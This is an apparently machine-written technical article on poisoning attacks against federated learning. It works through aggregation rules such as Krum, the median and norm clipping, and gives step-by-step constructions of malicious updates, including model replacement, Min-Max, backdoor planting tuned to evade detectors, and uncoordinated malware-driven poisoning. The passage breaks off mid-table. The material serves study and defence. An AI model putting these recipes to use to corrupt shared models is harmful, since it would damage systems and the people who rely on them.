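# Poisoning attacks in federated learning and the size of the space of client updates

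## Federated training and what a malicious client can send

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves the clients that own it, which may be phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which merges them into the next version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it with mobile phones in mind, because much of what people type and photograph is too private or too bulky to upload. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), Google has trained parts of its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple has trained its "Hey Siri" voice classifier.

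The server sees no raw data, so it cannot directly tell whether the numbers a client returns came from training. A malicious client, meaning one an attacker controls, can exploit this by sending numbers that damage the shared model, which researchers call poisoning. One explanation for why poisoning works is that a client can send so many different things. To judge this explanation, we need to be precise about what the server receives and what it does next.

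### One round of federated averaging

We can treat a neural network as a list of $d$ numbers, its parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks, with 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters, to read handwritten digits. We write $w_t$ for the list at the start of round $t$. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each of them $w_t$.
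2. Each selected client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction each parameter should move to reduce the error on that batch, moves every parameter a short step that way, and goes on to the next batch. With batches of size $B$ and $E$ passes over the data, this makes $E n_k / B$ steps.
3. The client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with. The difference, $\Delta_k$, is its client update: one number for every parameter.
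4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the shared model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size that the server chooses. This form of the formula comes from *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). In the original version of the method, clients send whole models and the server averages them, which is equivalent when $\eta = 1$.

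The formula in the last step is the server's aggregation rule. Each update has dimension $d$, and the update space is the set of all updates that the protocol lets a client send. In plain federated averaging, the update space contains every list of $d$ floating-point numbers, including lists that no training could have produced.

Honest updates also differ from one another, often by a lot, because clients hold different data. A phone, for example, holds its owner's photographs and messages, which are not a representative sample of everyone's. An unusual update is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

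An attacker's options depend heavily on who the clients are. In cross-device training, they are phones or other consumer gadgets. Avent and colleagues put a typical population at a million to ten billion devices, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 per round, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. Most devices take part at most once, the server keeps no identifier for them, and 5% or more drop out during a round. Because the server has no history for a device, it can only compare each update with the others from the same round. Cross-silo training involves some 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals, which are known by name and nearly always online. A malicious organisation can therefore poison every round, but it can be identified and is probably bound by a contract.

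### How one client controls a plain average

Suppose five clients with equally large datasets train a model with a single parameter. Four honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, which add up to 4.0. The attacker controls the fifth client and wants the average to be −10. The five values must then add up to −50, so the attacker sends −54, and the server computes (4 − 54)/5 = −10. The same method works for any other target, and in a model with a million parameters the attacker applies it to each parameter.

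Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case. Suppose the server computes any weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$, with fixed weights that are not zero. To make the result equal a chosen vector $U$, client $n$ sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i .$$

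An attacker must know the other clients' updates to make the average exactly $U$, but it can come close without knowing them. In the example, an attacker that treats the honest updates as zero sends −50, and the average is −9.2. Sun and colleagues describe the same approximation for real networks. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the attacker subtracts the current model from the one it wants and scales up the difference to cancel the averaging. This approximately replaces the shared model in one round. This analysis assumes that the attacker takes part in the round and does not cover how often that happens among millions of phones.

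### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) sorts attackers by objective, knowledge and capability. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on most inputs. A targeted attack aims to make the model err on particular inputs, such as ten specific photographs. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs with a chosen feature, which may occur naturally (cars in front of a striped background) or be a trigger pattern the attacker adds. Sun and colleagues, however, treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as one category. The explanation at issue here developed from work on untargeted attacks.

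In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data, for instance by swapping labels. The client then trains as instructed, so it can only send an update that training on some dataset would produce. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update itself and may pick any point in the update space. A large update space directly helps only an attacker who can choose from it freely. The distinction between the two attacks may not be sharp, though. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that data attacks and gradient attacks are in some sense equivalent.

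An attacker may or may not know the server's aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it knows both and that malicious clients coordinate perfectly. These assumptions are right for proving that a defence holds, but they favour the attacker when the aim is to show that an attack works. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that an attacker who reads the honest updates first must wait for the slowest client and may then miss its own upload deadline. A weaker attacker knows only the current model and the data on the devices it has compromised, and can train on that data to guess what honest updates look like.

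Shejwalkar and colleagues found attack papers that assume up to 25% of clients are malicious and defence papers that assume up to 50%, and judged both figures far too high for systems with many millions of users. The share of malicious clients in a single round can differ from the share in the population. Suppose attackers control 20% of a very large population and the server draws ten clients at random. On average two of the ten are malicious, but in about one round in thirty, five or more are. Honest clients are then no longer a majority, so a defence that relies on an honest majority has no guarantee in that round.

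### Rules that limit a minority

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a formula that limits the effect of a minority of arbitrary updates. In the definitions below, the server receives $n$ updates and assumes at most $f$ are malicious.

**Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and uses the single update with the lowest score as the aggregate. The selected update therefore has many others close to it. If the score included distances to all updates, one malicious client could shift their mean by sending a very large update, and a second could get its own update selected by placing it at the new mean. The published guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$.

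**Multi-Krum** averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it accepts updates from a somewhat wider region around the majority and gives each accepted update a weight of $1/m$. Blanchard and colleagues picked the $m$ updates by running Krum repeatedly and left open whether scoring all the updates only once would be safe. Bareilles and colleagues proved nine years later that it would be.

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. **Trimmed mean** also works parameter by parameter, but drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both rules accept any update a client sends, because they discard individual values rather than whole updates. If malicious clients are a minority, and trimmed mean drops at least as many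 values from each end as there are malicious clients, the result for each parameter stays between the lowest and highest honest values.

**Norm clipping** limits only the length of an update, $\|\Delta\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server divides any update longer than a limit $M$ by $\|\Delta\|_2 / M$, which shrinks it to length $M$, and then averages as usual. The accepted region is a ball of radius $M$ around zero, so the attacker can still choose any direction.

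The earlier example with five clients shows how these regions differ. The honest average is 1.0. The last column gives the lowest aggregate the fifth client could produce by choosing which number to send.

| Aggregation rule | Aggregate if the fifth client sends −54 | Lowest aggregate it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10 | no limit |
| Krum ($f = 1$) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Multi-Krum ($f = 1$, $m = 4$) | 1.00 | 0.74 |
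| Coordinate-wise median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Norm clipping ($M = 1.5$) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Krum does not select the crude malicious value of −54, so it has no effect on the aggregate. Krum does select a malicious value of 0.71, because it has close neighbours at 0.7 and 0.9, and that value becomes the entire aggregate. The attacker's leeway is the distance that a malicious update can move the aggregate while the server still accepts it, and every rule in the table leaves some. One parameter and five clients are enough to show a mechanism, but not to rank the rules. Yin and colleagues had already warned that moderate malicious values, which are hard to detect, can cause a significant loss of performance.

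Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues split CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, unevenly among 1,000 clients. The plain average, trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum, which keeps only one update, reached 46.9%. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that Krum and trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of attackers. Every rule that compares updates also requires the server to read each one, which secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum, is designed to prevent. Such drawbacks may explain why 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed list no robust rule.

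### The claim, and three meanings of "large"

Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2023), in *Every Vote Counts*, argue that the key factor in the success of poisoning is "the large space of model updates available to the clients to choose from". The extended version, *FRL* (2021), adds that this space lets malicious clients "search for the most poisonous model updates", for example by solving an optimisation problem. By their account, plain averaging lets the attacker choose any update in the space, while robust rules limit the attacker to a "safe zone" that still contains a continuum of options. Their remedy is Federated Rank Learning (FRL), in which clients send rankings of a fixed network's connections instead of numerical updates.

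"Large" can refer to at least three properties of an update space, all of which appear in the paper. Distinguishing them matters because a defence can change one without changing the others.

The most obvious reason the space of client updates is large is that each update has many dimensions. Mozaffari and colleagues write that "large-dimension model updates" give malicious clients flexibility. Bareilles and colleagues also say that high dimension opens a vast space of attack strategies, but they give a slightly different reason, which is that malicious updates are hard to recognise in a very large, nonlinear network. On their account, the problem depends as much on the server's ability to detect malicious updates as on the attacker's ability to search for them.

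The space of client updates can also be large because each dimension can take many values. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that a client can rank four connections in 4! = 24 ways, whereas four 32-bit parameters allow up to $2^{128}$ combinations, or roughly $3 \times 10^{38}$. They stress this contrast between discrete and continuous updates most.

The last factor is the width of the accepted range, meaning how far a malicious update can be from the honest ones and still be accepted. Norm clipping narrows this range without removing any parameters, but the attacker can still choose from an enormous number of values.

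The attack on the plain average depended on the range of accepted values, not on the dimension or the number of options. The update had only one dimension, and the attack would succeed equally well if the protocol allowed only two values, 1 and −54. The four honest clients would send 1, the attacker would send −54, and the average would again be −10. If the two permitted values were 1 and −1, the attacker could pull the average no lower than 0.6. Moving from numbers to rankings changes the possible values, the range and the aggregation rule together, so a good result for FRL would not reveal which change was responsible.

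Robust rules complicate this because several of them set the accepted range by the distances between honest updates, and those distances depend on the number of parameters, $d$. Two updates that differ by 0.1 in every parameter are $0.1\sqrt{d}$ apart, which is 0.1 for the toy model and about 129 for the larger digit network. If honest updates are routinely that far apart, a distance-based rule has to accept malicious updates at similar distances, and the attacker may concentrate the whole permitted distance on the few parameters where it does the most harm.

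## How attackers compute a poisoned update

An attacker who controls some of the clients in a round must choose the updates they send. If the server takes a plain average, the attacker can use algebra alone to find updates that move the average to any target. If the server uses a robust aggregation rule, the more harmful an update is, the more likely the server is to discard it or reduce its effect. In most published attacks, the attacker therefore chooses updates by solving an optimisation problem. These attacks differ in their objective, their constraints and how much the attacker has to know.

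### The general problem

Suppose $n$ clients send updates in a round and the first $f$ are malicious. Write $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ for the updates that all $n$ would send if nobody attacked, and $A$ for the server's aggregation rule. The attacker replaces its own $f$ updates with $\Delta'_1, \dots, \Delta'_f$ and tries to move the aggregate as far as possible:

$$\max_{\Delta'_1, \dots, \Delta'_f} \; \big\| A(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) - A(\Delta'_1, \dots, \Delta'_f, \Delta_{f+1}, \dots, \Delta_n) \big\|_2$$

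The requirement that the server accept the updates is implicit in $A$. If Krum selects none of the malicious updates, the aggregate is an honest update and the attacker has gained little. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) pose the problem in almost this form in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, but they replace the first term with $\mu$, the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows.

The distance an attack moves the model is only a proxy for damage, since a model can move far without getting worse. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report one case, with Krum and handwritten digits, in which pushing against the average of the honest updates made the model more accurate.

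Solving the problem exactly is very hard. With 20 malicious clients and the larger of the two digit networks described earlier, the attacker has to choose more than 33 million numbers at once. Robust rules also sort, select and discard, so they are generally not differentiable, and the attacker cannot simply follow a gradient to the best answer. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr get round both difficulties by fixing a direction $p$ in advance and having every malicious client send the same update:

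$$\Delta' = \mu + \gamma p$$

The only unknown left is the step size $\gamma$. They try three directions:

- $p = -\mu / \|\mu\|_2$, which points exactly against the honest average;
- $p = -\operatorname{sign}(\mu)$, which pushes every parameter by the same amount against the way it was about to move;
- $p = -\sigma$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, so that the push is largest where honest clients disagree most and a large deviation is least conspicuous.

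To find $\gamma$, the attacker runs its own copy of the server's aggregation rule. It starts with a large value and lowers it until the rule accepts the update. It then raises and lowers $\gamma$ in ever smaller steps to approximate the largest value that passes. For Krum, the update passes if Krum selects it. For Multi-Krum, all $f$ malicious updates have to be in the set that the server averages, which also leaves fewer places for honest ones. Trimmed mean and the median do not accept or reject whole updates, so for these rules the attacker looks for the $\gamma$ that moves the aggregate furthest.

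The method works at four levels of knowledge, since the attacker may or may not know the aggregation rule and may or may not know the honest updates. An attacker who doesn't know the honest updates computes $\mu$ from the updates its own devices would have sent if they had behaved honestly. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that an attacker who knows both the rule and the honest updates has limited practical significance, but they include this case to measure how severe an attack could be.

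### Scaling one update until it replaces the model

The oldest of these attacks needs no search. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, start from a server that multiplies the sum of the updates by $\eta / N$, where $N$ is the number of all participants and not only of those in the round. If the attacker has trained a model $X$ and wants the server to end the round with it, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues for steering a weighted sum becomes

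$$\Delta' = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest } i} \Delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

Sun and colleagues describe this approximation for late training. With 100 participants, ten in each round, and $\eta = 10$, the server replaces its model with the average of the ten local ones, and the attacker multiplies its difference from the server's model by 10. If $\eta = 1$, each update counts for a tenth as much, so the factor is 100.

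Plain averaging does not constrain the attacker, who needs to know only the current model $w_t$ and the weight $\eta / N$ that its update will receive. The attack's weakness is the length of its update. If the server rejects updates longer than $M$, the attacker can scale $X - w_t$ by at most $M / \|X - w_t\|_2$, and one round may no longer be enough to replace the model.

### Pushing every parameter the wrong way

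Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, replaced distance with a more pointed objective. Let $s$ be a list of $d$ signs, where $s_j = 1$ if parameter $j$ would increase in this round without an attack and $s_j = -1$ if it would decrease. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\Delta'_1, \dots, \Delta'_f} \; s^{T}(w - w')$$

where $w$ is the shared model after an honest round and $w'$ the model after a poisoned one. The expression adds up how far the attack has pushed each parameter against its intended course. Movement in the intended direction counts as a loss, whereas the plain distance would count it as success. Fang and colleagues tried both objectives and found them about equally good against Krum, but the directed one much better against trimmed mean and the median.

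They tailor the solution to the rule. For Krum, they name two obstacles to an exact solution: the constraint is highly nonlinear and the search space is large. They therefore restrict the first malicious update to

$$\Delta'_1 = -\lambda s$$

and look for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects it. (They work with whole models and not with updates, which makes no difference for the rules they study.) The other $f - 1$ malicious clients send nearly identical updates. These copies matter because they supply $f - 1$ of the neighbours that Krum counts, at almost no distance. With 100 clients of which 20 are malicious, Krum looks at 78 neighbours, so the malicious update has to be reasonably close to only 59 honest ones.

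Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit on $\lambda$, which in terms of updates reads

$$\lambda \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{(n-2f-1)\,d}\; \min_{i} \sum_{l \in N_i} \|\Delta_l - \Delta_i\|_2^2} \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \max_i \|\Delta_i\|_2$$

Here $i$ runs over the honest clients and $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ honest updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The limit follows from Krum's scoring. If Krum selects the malicious update, that update's score is no higher than the lowest honest score. The malicious update's score includes its squared distances to at least $n - 2f - 1$ honest updates, so its squared distance to the nearest of them is at most the lowest honest score divided by $n - 2f - 1$. The length of the malicious update is at most its distance to that neighbour plus the neighbour's length. Since $-\lambda s$ has length $\lambda\sqrt{d}$, dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives the formula.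 The first term measures how much the honest updates differ and the second how large they are, so an attacker can use a larger $\lambda$ when either is large.

The attacker starts at this limit and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr object that this search stops at the first value that works. If Krum would also accept every smaller value, the search can end at little more than half the largest $\lambda$ that Krum would accept. They also describe the attack as starting from the honest average, $\mu - \gamma \operatorname{sign}(\mu)$, whereas the original starts from the model the server sent out. Fang and colleagues had tried starting from the model that Krum would otherwise have chosen and found it less effective, so the results of testing "the Fang attack" may depend on which version the testers used.

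Against trimmed mean, the attacker does not tune a step. If parameter $j$ was about to decrease, all malicious clients send values above the highest honest value, and if it was about to increase, they send values below the lowest. Fang and colleagues state that this is an optimal solution to their problem. The attack works even though the server discards the malicious values, because a rule that drops $f$ values from each end drops the malicious values at one end and $f$ honest values at the other. In the earlier example with five clients, the server lost the honest 1.4 in this way, and a malicious value of −5,400 would have done the same harm as −54. Fang and colleagues keep the malicious values close to the honest extreme only so that they do not stand out. They attack the median in the same way.

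An attacker that cannot see the honest updates estimates what it needs from the updates its own devices would have sent if they were honest. It takes the signs $s$ from the average of these updates. To attack Krum, it looks for a $\lambda$ at which Krum selects the malicious update over them, and adds copies of the malicious update if it finds none. To attack trimmed mean, it computes the average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter and sends values between three and four standard deviations from the average. If the values follow a normal distribution and 80 clients are honest, a value at $\mu_j + 3\sigma_j$ exceeds all 80 honest values with probability 0.898, and one at $\mu_j + 4\sigma_j$ does so with probability 0.998.

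### Staying inside the spread of honest updates

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the rule or guesses it. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, argued that it can do without, because every rule has to tolerate the ordinary variation among honest clients. Their malicious update shifts each parameter by a fixed number $z$ of standard deviations:

$$\Delta'_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j$$

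The paper's algorithm adds $z\sigma_j$ instead of subtracting it. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the derivation below works either way. It uses 50 clients, 24 of them malicious.

1. A majority of 50 is 26. The attacker has 24 and so is two short.
2. If two honest clients happen to have values even further out than the malicious one, those two and the 24 malicious clients form a majority on that side, and the median is the malicious value itself.
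3. The attacker therefore wants the most extreme $z$ that still leaves two clients beyond it. Baruch and colleagues set the share of values on the near side to $(50 - 2)/50 = 0.96$.
4. In a table of the normal distribution, 96% of values lie below 1.75 standard deviations, so $z = 1.75$.

The third step overestimates how many honest values will lie beyond the malicious one. Only 26 clients are honest, and on average one of 26 normal values lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations. The chance that at least two do is about 28%. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks, gives a formula that divides by the number of honest clients. The share then becomes $24/26 \approx 0.923$ and $z$ falls to about 1.43, at which two or more honest values lie beyond the malicious one about 60% of the time. Falling short of two weakens the attack only a little. If only one honest value lies further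 out, the median is halfway between the malicious value and the most extreme honest value short of it.

The permitted shift depends heavily on the number of malicious clients. When ten of 50 clients are malicious, the attacker is 16 short of a majority, and $z$ drops to 0.47 by the original formula and to about 0.25 by the other. Baruch and colleagues kept $z$ at or below 1.5 in their experiments to allow for errors in estimating the average and the spread. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses 1.5 in its tests.

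"A Little Is Enough" derived $z$ for trimmed mean and then found that the same update also defeats Krum. The distances between updates suggest why. The expected squared distance between two independent honest updates is $2\|\sigma\|_2^2$, and between the malicious update and an honest one it is $(1 + z^2)\|\sigma\|_2^2$. When $z$ is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they typically are to one another, and its identical copies improve its Krum score further.

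Researchers disagree about whether this attacker must know the honest updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that the attack assumes complete knowledge of them. Baruch and colleagues present it as the first attack that doesn't need this knowledge, because the malicious clients can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from their own data. That estimate depends on Baruch and colleagues' assumption that all clients draw data from the same distribution, which is often false in federated learning.

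### Reversing the inner product

Inner-product manipulation puts the malicious update on the line through zero and the honest average $\mu$:

$$\Delta' = -\varepsilon \mu, \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

The inner product of two updates, $\langle a, b \rangle$, multiplies them parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. If $\mu$ points in the direction in which the model's error falls fastest, a short move $a$ changes the error by roughly $-c\,\langle \mu, a \rangle$ for some positive $c$. An aggregate whose inner product with $\mu$ is negative therefore makes the model worse, however short it is, so the attacker tries to make $\langle \mu, A(\dots) \rangle$ negative.

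If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious and each sends $-\varepsilon\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average honest update, a plain average reverses the direction of training only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $(n - f)/f$, which is 4 if two of ten clients are malicious. Krum selects a single update, so if it picks a malicious one, any positive $\varepsilon$ reverses the direction. A small $\varepsilon$ also makes selection more likely, because the malicious update is $(1 + \varepsilon)\|\mu\|_2$ away from the honest average, which can be less than the distance of a typical honest update if honest updates vary a lot. The attacker needs an estimate of $\mu$ and some idea of which $\varepsilon$ the server will accept.

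With $\varepsilon = 1$, malicious clients reverse the honest update without changing its length, so a limit on length alone cannot detect the attack. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) includes this attack in its tests under the name sign-flipping.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed two attacks for an attacker that does not know the rule and so cannot run a copy of it. They reasoned that robust rules discard updates that lie far from the rest, so the attacker can use the distances between honest updates as its own test. Min-Max takes the largest step at which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

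$$\max_{\gamma} \; \gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i} \|\Delta' - \Delta_i\|_2 \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|_2, \qquad \Delta' = \mu + \gamma p$$

Min-Sum replaces the largest distance with a sum of squares:

$$\max_{\gamma} \; \gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i} \|\Delta' - \Delta_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; \max_{i} \sum_{j} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|_2^2$$

Both attacks maximise the step and only cap the distances, so their names are misleading. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* also misleadingly describes Min-Sum as maximising the sum of distances to the other malicious updates. The original attack caps the distances to honest updates, and all its malicious updates are the same.

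Min-Max can be worked by hand in two dimensions. Suppose three honest clients send $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their average is $\mu = (0.67, 0.67)$. The attacker controls a fourth client and chooses the direction opposite the average, $p = -(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the malicious update has the form $(x, x)$.

1. The honest updates furthest apart are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This is the cap.
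2. As $x$ falls below 0.67, the malicious update moves away from $(1, 1)$ fastest. Its distance from that point is $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - x)$, which reaches the cap at $x = 0$.
3. At $x = 0$, the other two honest updates are at a distance of 1, well inside the cap.

The poisoned update is therefore $(0, 0)$, reached with a step of $\gamma = 0.67\sqrt{2} \approx 0.94$. The average of all four updates is $(0.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(0.67, 0.67)$. The model still moves in the right direction but covers only three quarters of the distance.

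Min-Sum is stricter here. Its cap is 3, the sum of the squared distances from $(1, 0)$ to the other two honest updates. The largest allowed step is therefore 0.75, which gives a poisoned update of $(0.14, 0.14)$ and moves the average only to about $(0.53, 0.53)$.

The attack becomes much stronger if honest clients disagree more. If the first two honest updates are instead $(3, -2)$ and $(-2, 3)$, the honest average stays at $(0.67, 0.67)$, but the cap rises to 7.07 and the poisoned update becomes $(-3.83, -3.83)$. The average of all four updates is then about $(-0.46, -0.46)$, so the model moves backwards. The number of parameters, the honest average and the attacker's method are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the wider spread of the honest updates.

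*FedReview* (2024) points out that these formulas simplify when $p = -\mu / \|\mu\|_2$. The malicious update is then the honest average $\mu$ multiplied by $-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = \gamma / \|\mu\|_2 - 1$. Min-Max along this direction is thus inner-product manipulation with an $\varepsilon$ computed from the distances between honest updates. In *FedReview*'s tests, $\varepsilon$ was too small for the attack to cancel the honest updates. The same happened in the first example, where $\varepsilon$ is zero.

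Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances from $\mu + \gamma p$ to the honest updates. Because $\mu$ is the average of those updates, this sum depends only on the length of $\gamma p$, not its direction. The allowed region is therefore a ball around $\mu$, and the attacker can go equally far in each of its $d$ dimensions. Choosing the most harmful direction doesn't make the update easier to detect, provided the server judges only by such distances.

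### Planting a backdoor within the same limits

A backdoor attacker cannot just push against the honest updates, because the model has to keep working on ordinary inputs. Baruch and colleagues let training find the direction. The attacker starts from the average $\mu$ of its own clients' parameters and trains on inputs that carry the trigger, labelled with the output it wants. The quantity it minimises is

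$$\alpha\, \ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1 - \alpha) \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left( \frac{\text{new}_j - \text{old}_j}{\max(z\,\sigma_j,\; 10^{-5})} \right)^{2}$$

The first term is the error on the backdoor inputs. The second penalizes moving parameters away from their original values, with distance measured in units of the shift $z\sigma_j$ that *A Little Is Enough* permits. A parameter that stays within its permitted shift adds less than 1 to the sum, while one that moves three times the permitted shift adds 9. The tiny constant prevents division by a number close to zero. The attacker uses the smallest $\alpha$ that still plants the backdoor. After training, it moves any parameter still outside $\mu_j \pm z\sigma_j$ to the nearest end of that range.

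Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their version of this idea constrain-and-scale. The attacker trains on a mixture of correctly labelled and backdoored inputs, and adds a term to the training loss that measures how anomalous the model would look to the server's detector. This term can be based on any detector the attacker can imitate, including one that compares the direction of the submitted model with that of the shared model. After training, the attacker scales the model up as before.

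These backdoor attacks search the update space much more fully than untargeted attacks do, because training adjusts all $d$ parameters separately and the solution may be anywhere in a $d$-dimensional box. The attacker needs its backdoor examples, the current model and an estimate of which updates the server will accept.

One difficulty is that later honest updates tend to overwrite a backdoor. A variant called Neurotoxin has the attacker plant it in parameters that honest clients seldom change. The attacker looks at the last aggregated update, which it can compute from two successive shared models, and marks the set $T$ of parameters that moved most. It then solves

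$$\min_{\Delta'} \; \ell_{\text{backdoor}}(w_t + \Delta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta'_j = 0 \text{ for all } j \in T$$

Honest training mostly changes the parameters in $T$, so it leaves the backdoor largely intact. Unlike pushing against the average, this method depends on dimension in that the model must have enough parameters that honest training barely changes to hold the backdoor.

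### Attacking without seeing any honest update

The attacks so far plan one round at a time, and the untargeted ones take their direction from honest updates or an estimate of them. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, identify a problem with this. The direction of honest training changes from round to round, so an attacker that opposes it may push a parameter up in one round and down in the next, and part of its work cancels out. Their attack, PoisonedFL, looks at the whole training run. If $g^t$ is the aggregate in round $t$ and there are $R$ rounds, the attacker wants

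$$\max \; \Big\| \sum_{t=1}^{R} g^t \Big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{R} g^t\Big) = s$$

Here $s$ is a list of random signs that the attacker draws once, before it starts. The reason for using random signs is that a model moved far enough in a random direction comes close to guessing. No attacker can solve this problem in round $t$, because it does not know the later updates. Xie and colleagues therefore require the aggregate to have the signs $s$ in every round, and approximate that by giving the malicious updates those signs:

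$$\Delta'^{\,t} = \lambda^t\, v^t \odot s, \qquad \lambda^t = c^t\, \|w_{t-1} - w_{t-2}\|_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication parameter by parameter, and here $w_{t-1}$ is the model that clients receive at the start of round $t$. The vector $v^t$ has length 1 and sets the relative size of the change to each parameter. The attacker computes it by taking the last change in the shared model, subtracting its own last update rescaled to the same length, and keeping the absolute values. The result roughly shows which parameters honest clients are moving a lot and which only a little. The factor $\lambda^t$ makes the update larger when the shared model has recently been changing quickly.

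The attacker adjusts the remaining quantity, $c^t$, depending on whether the attack seems to be working. It counts how many parameters of the shared model have moved in the direction of $s$ over a fixed number of past rounds. If the server has been filtering out the malicious updates, each parameter matches its random sign half the time, and the count follows a binomial distribution with $d$ trials. If a count at least this high would occur by chance at most 1% of the time, the attacker concludes that its updates are getting past the filter and keeps $c^t$. Otherwise it lowers $c^t$.

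This check becomes more sensitive as the model grows. For the digit network with 1,663,370 parameters, the count passes at about 833,200, or 50.09% of the total. If the parameters are as independent as the test assumes, the attacker can detect even a very slight effect.

PoisonedFL thus drops the assumption that the attacker has access to honest updates or honest training data. The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule either, only the published shared models, so the malicious clients can be fake devices running on a laptop. These clients still have to coordinate, because they all use the same $s$ and the same magnitudes.

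Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, remove the coordination. In their non-collusive setting, malware infects many devices, and each then works out its poisoned update alone, without exchanging anything with the others or with a control server. An infected device computes the update $\Delta_i$ that it would honestly send and shifts it:

$$\Delta'_i = \Delta_i + \gamma p_i, \qquad p_i = -\frac{\Delta_i}{\|\Delta_i\|_2} \quad \text{or} \quad p_i = -\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_i)}{\|\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_i)\|_2}$$

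The third of the earlier directions, against the standard deviations, is not available, because a single device has only one update and cannot measure a spread. For the same reason it cannot compute the distances that Min-Max uses. Mouri and colleagues want the largest $\gamma$ that would not be an outlier among the distances between honest updates, and estimate it from the history of the shared model. For each parameter, the device lists the changes from one round to the next and takes their median, $\mathrm{med}_j$. It also takes the median of their absolute deviations from $\mathrm{med}_j$, which it calls $\mathrm{mad}_j$. The step is then

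$$\gamma = \|\mathrm{med} + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{mad}\|_2$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes the attack more aggressive. Medians keep a few erratic rounds from distorting the estimate. The method assumes that, after enough rounds, successive shared models lie about as far apart as the updates of different honest clients. That can only be roughly true. Averaging cancels some of the differences between clients, so the shared model may move less than clients differ, and $\lambda$ has to make up for it.

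The attacks on Krum benefit from having malicious updates at zero distance from one another. XFED lacks this advantage because its malicious updates differ from device to device. Unlike PoisonedFL, it also needs genuine devices with their own training data.

### A direction to push in and a step size to tune

For the untargeted attacks and model replacement, two choices determine the malicious update.

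| Attack | Direction | What sets the step size | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | Towards the attacker's own model | The weight of one update in the average | That weight |
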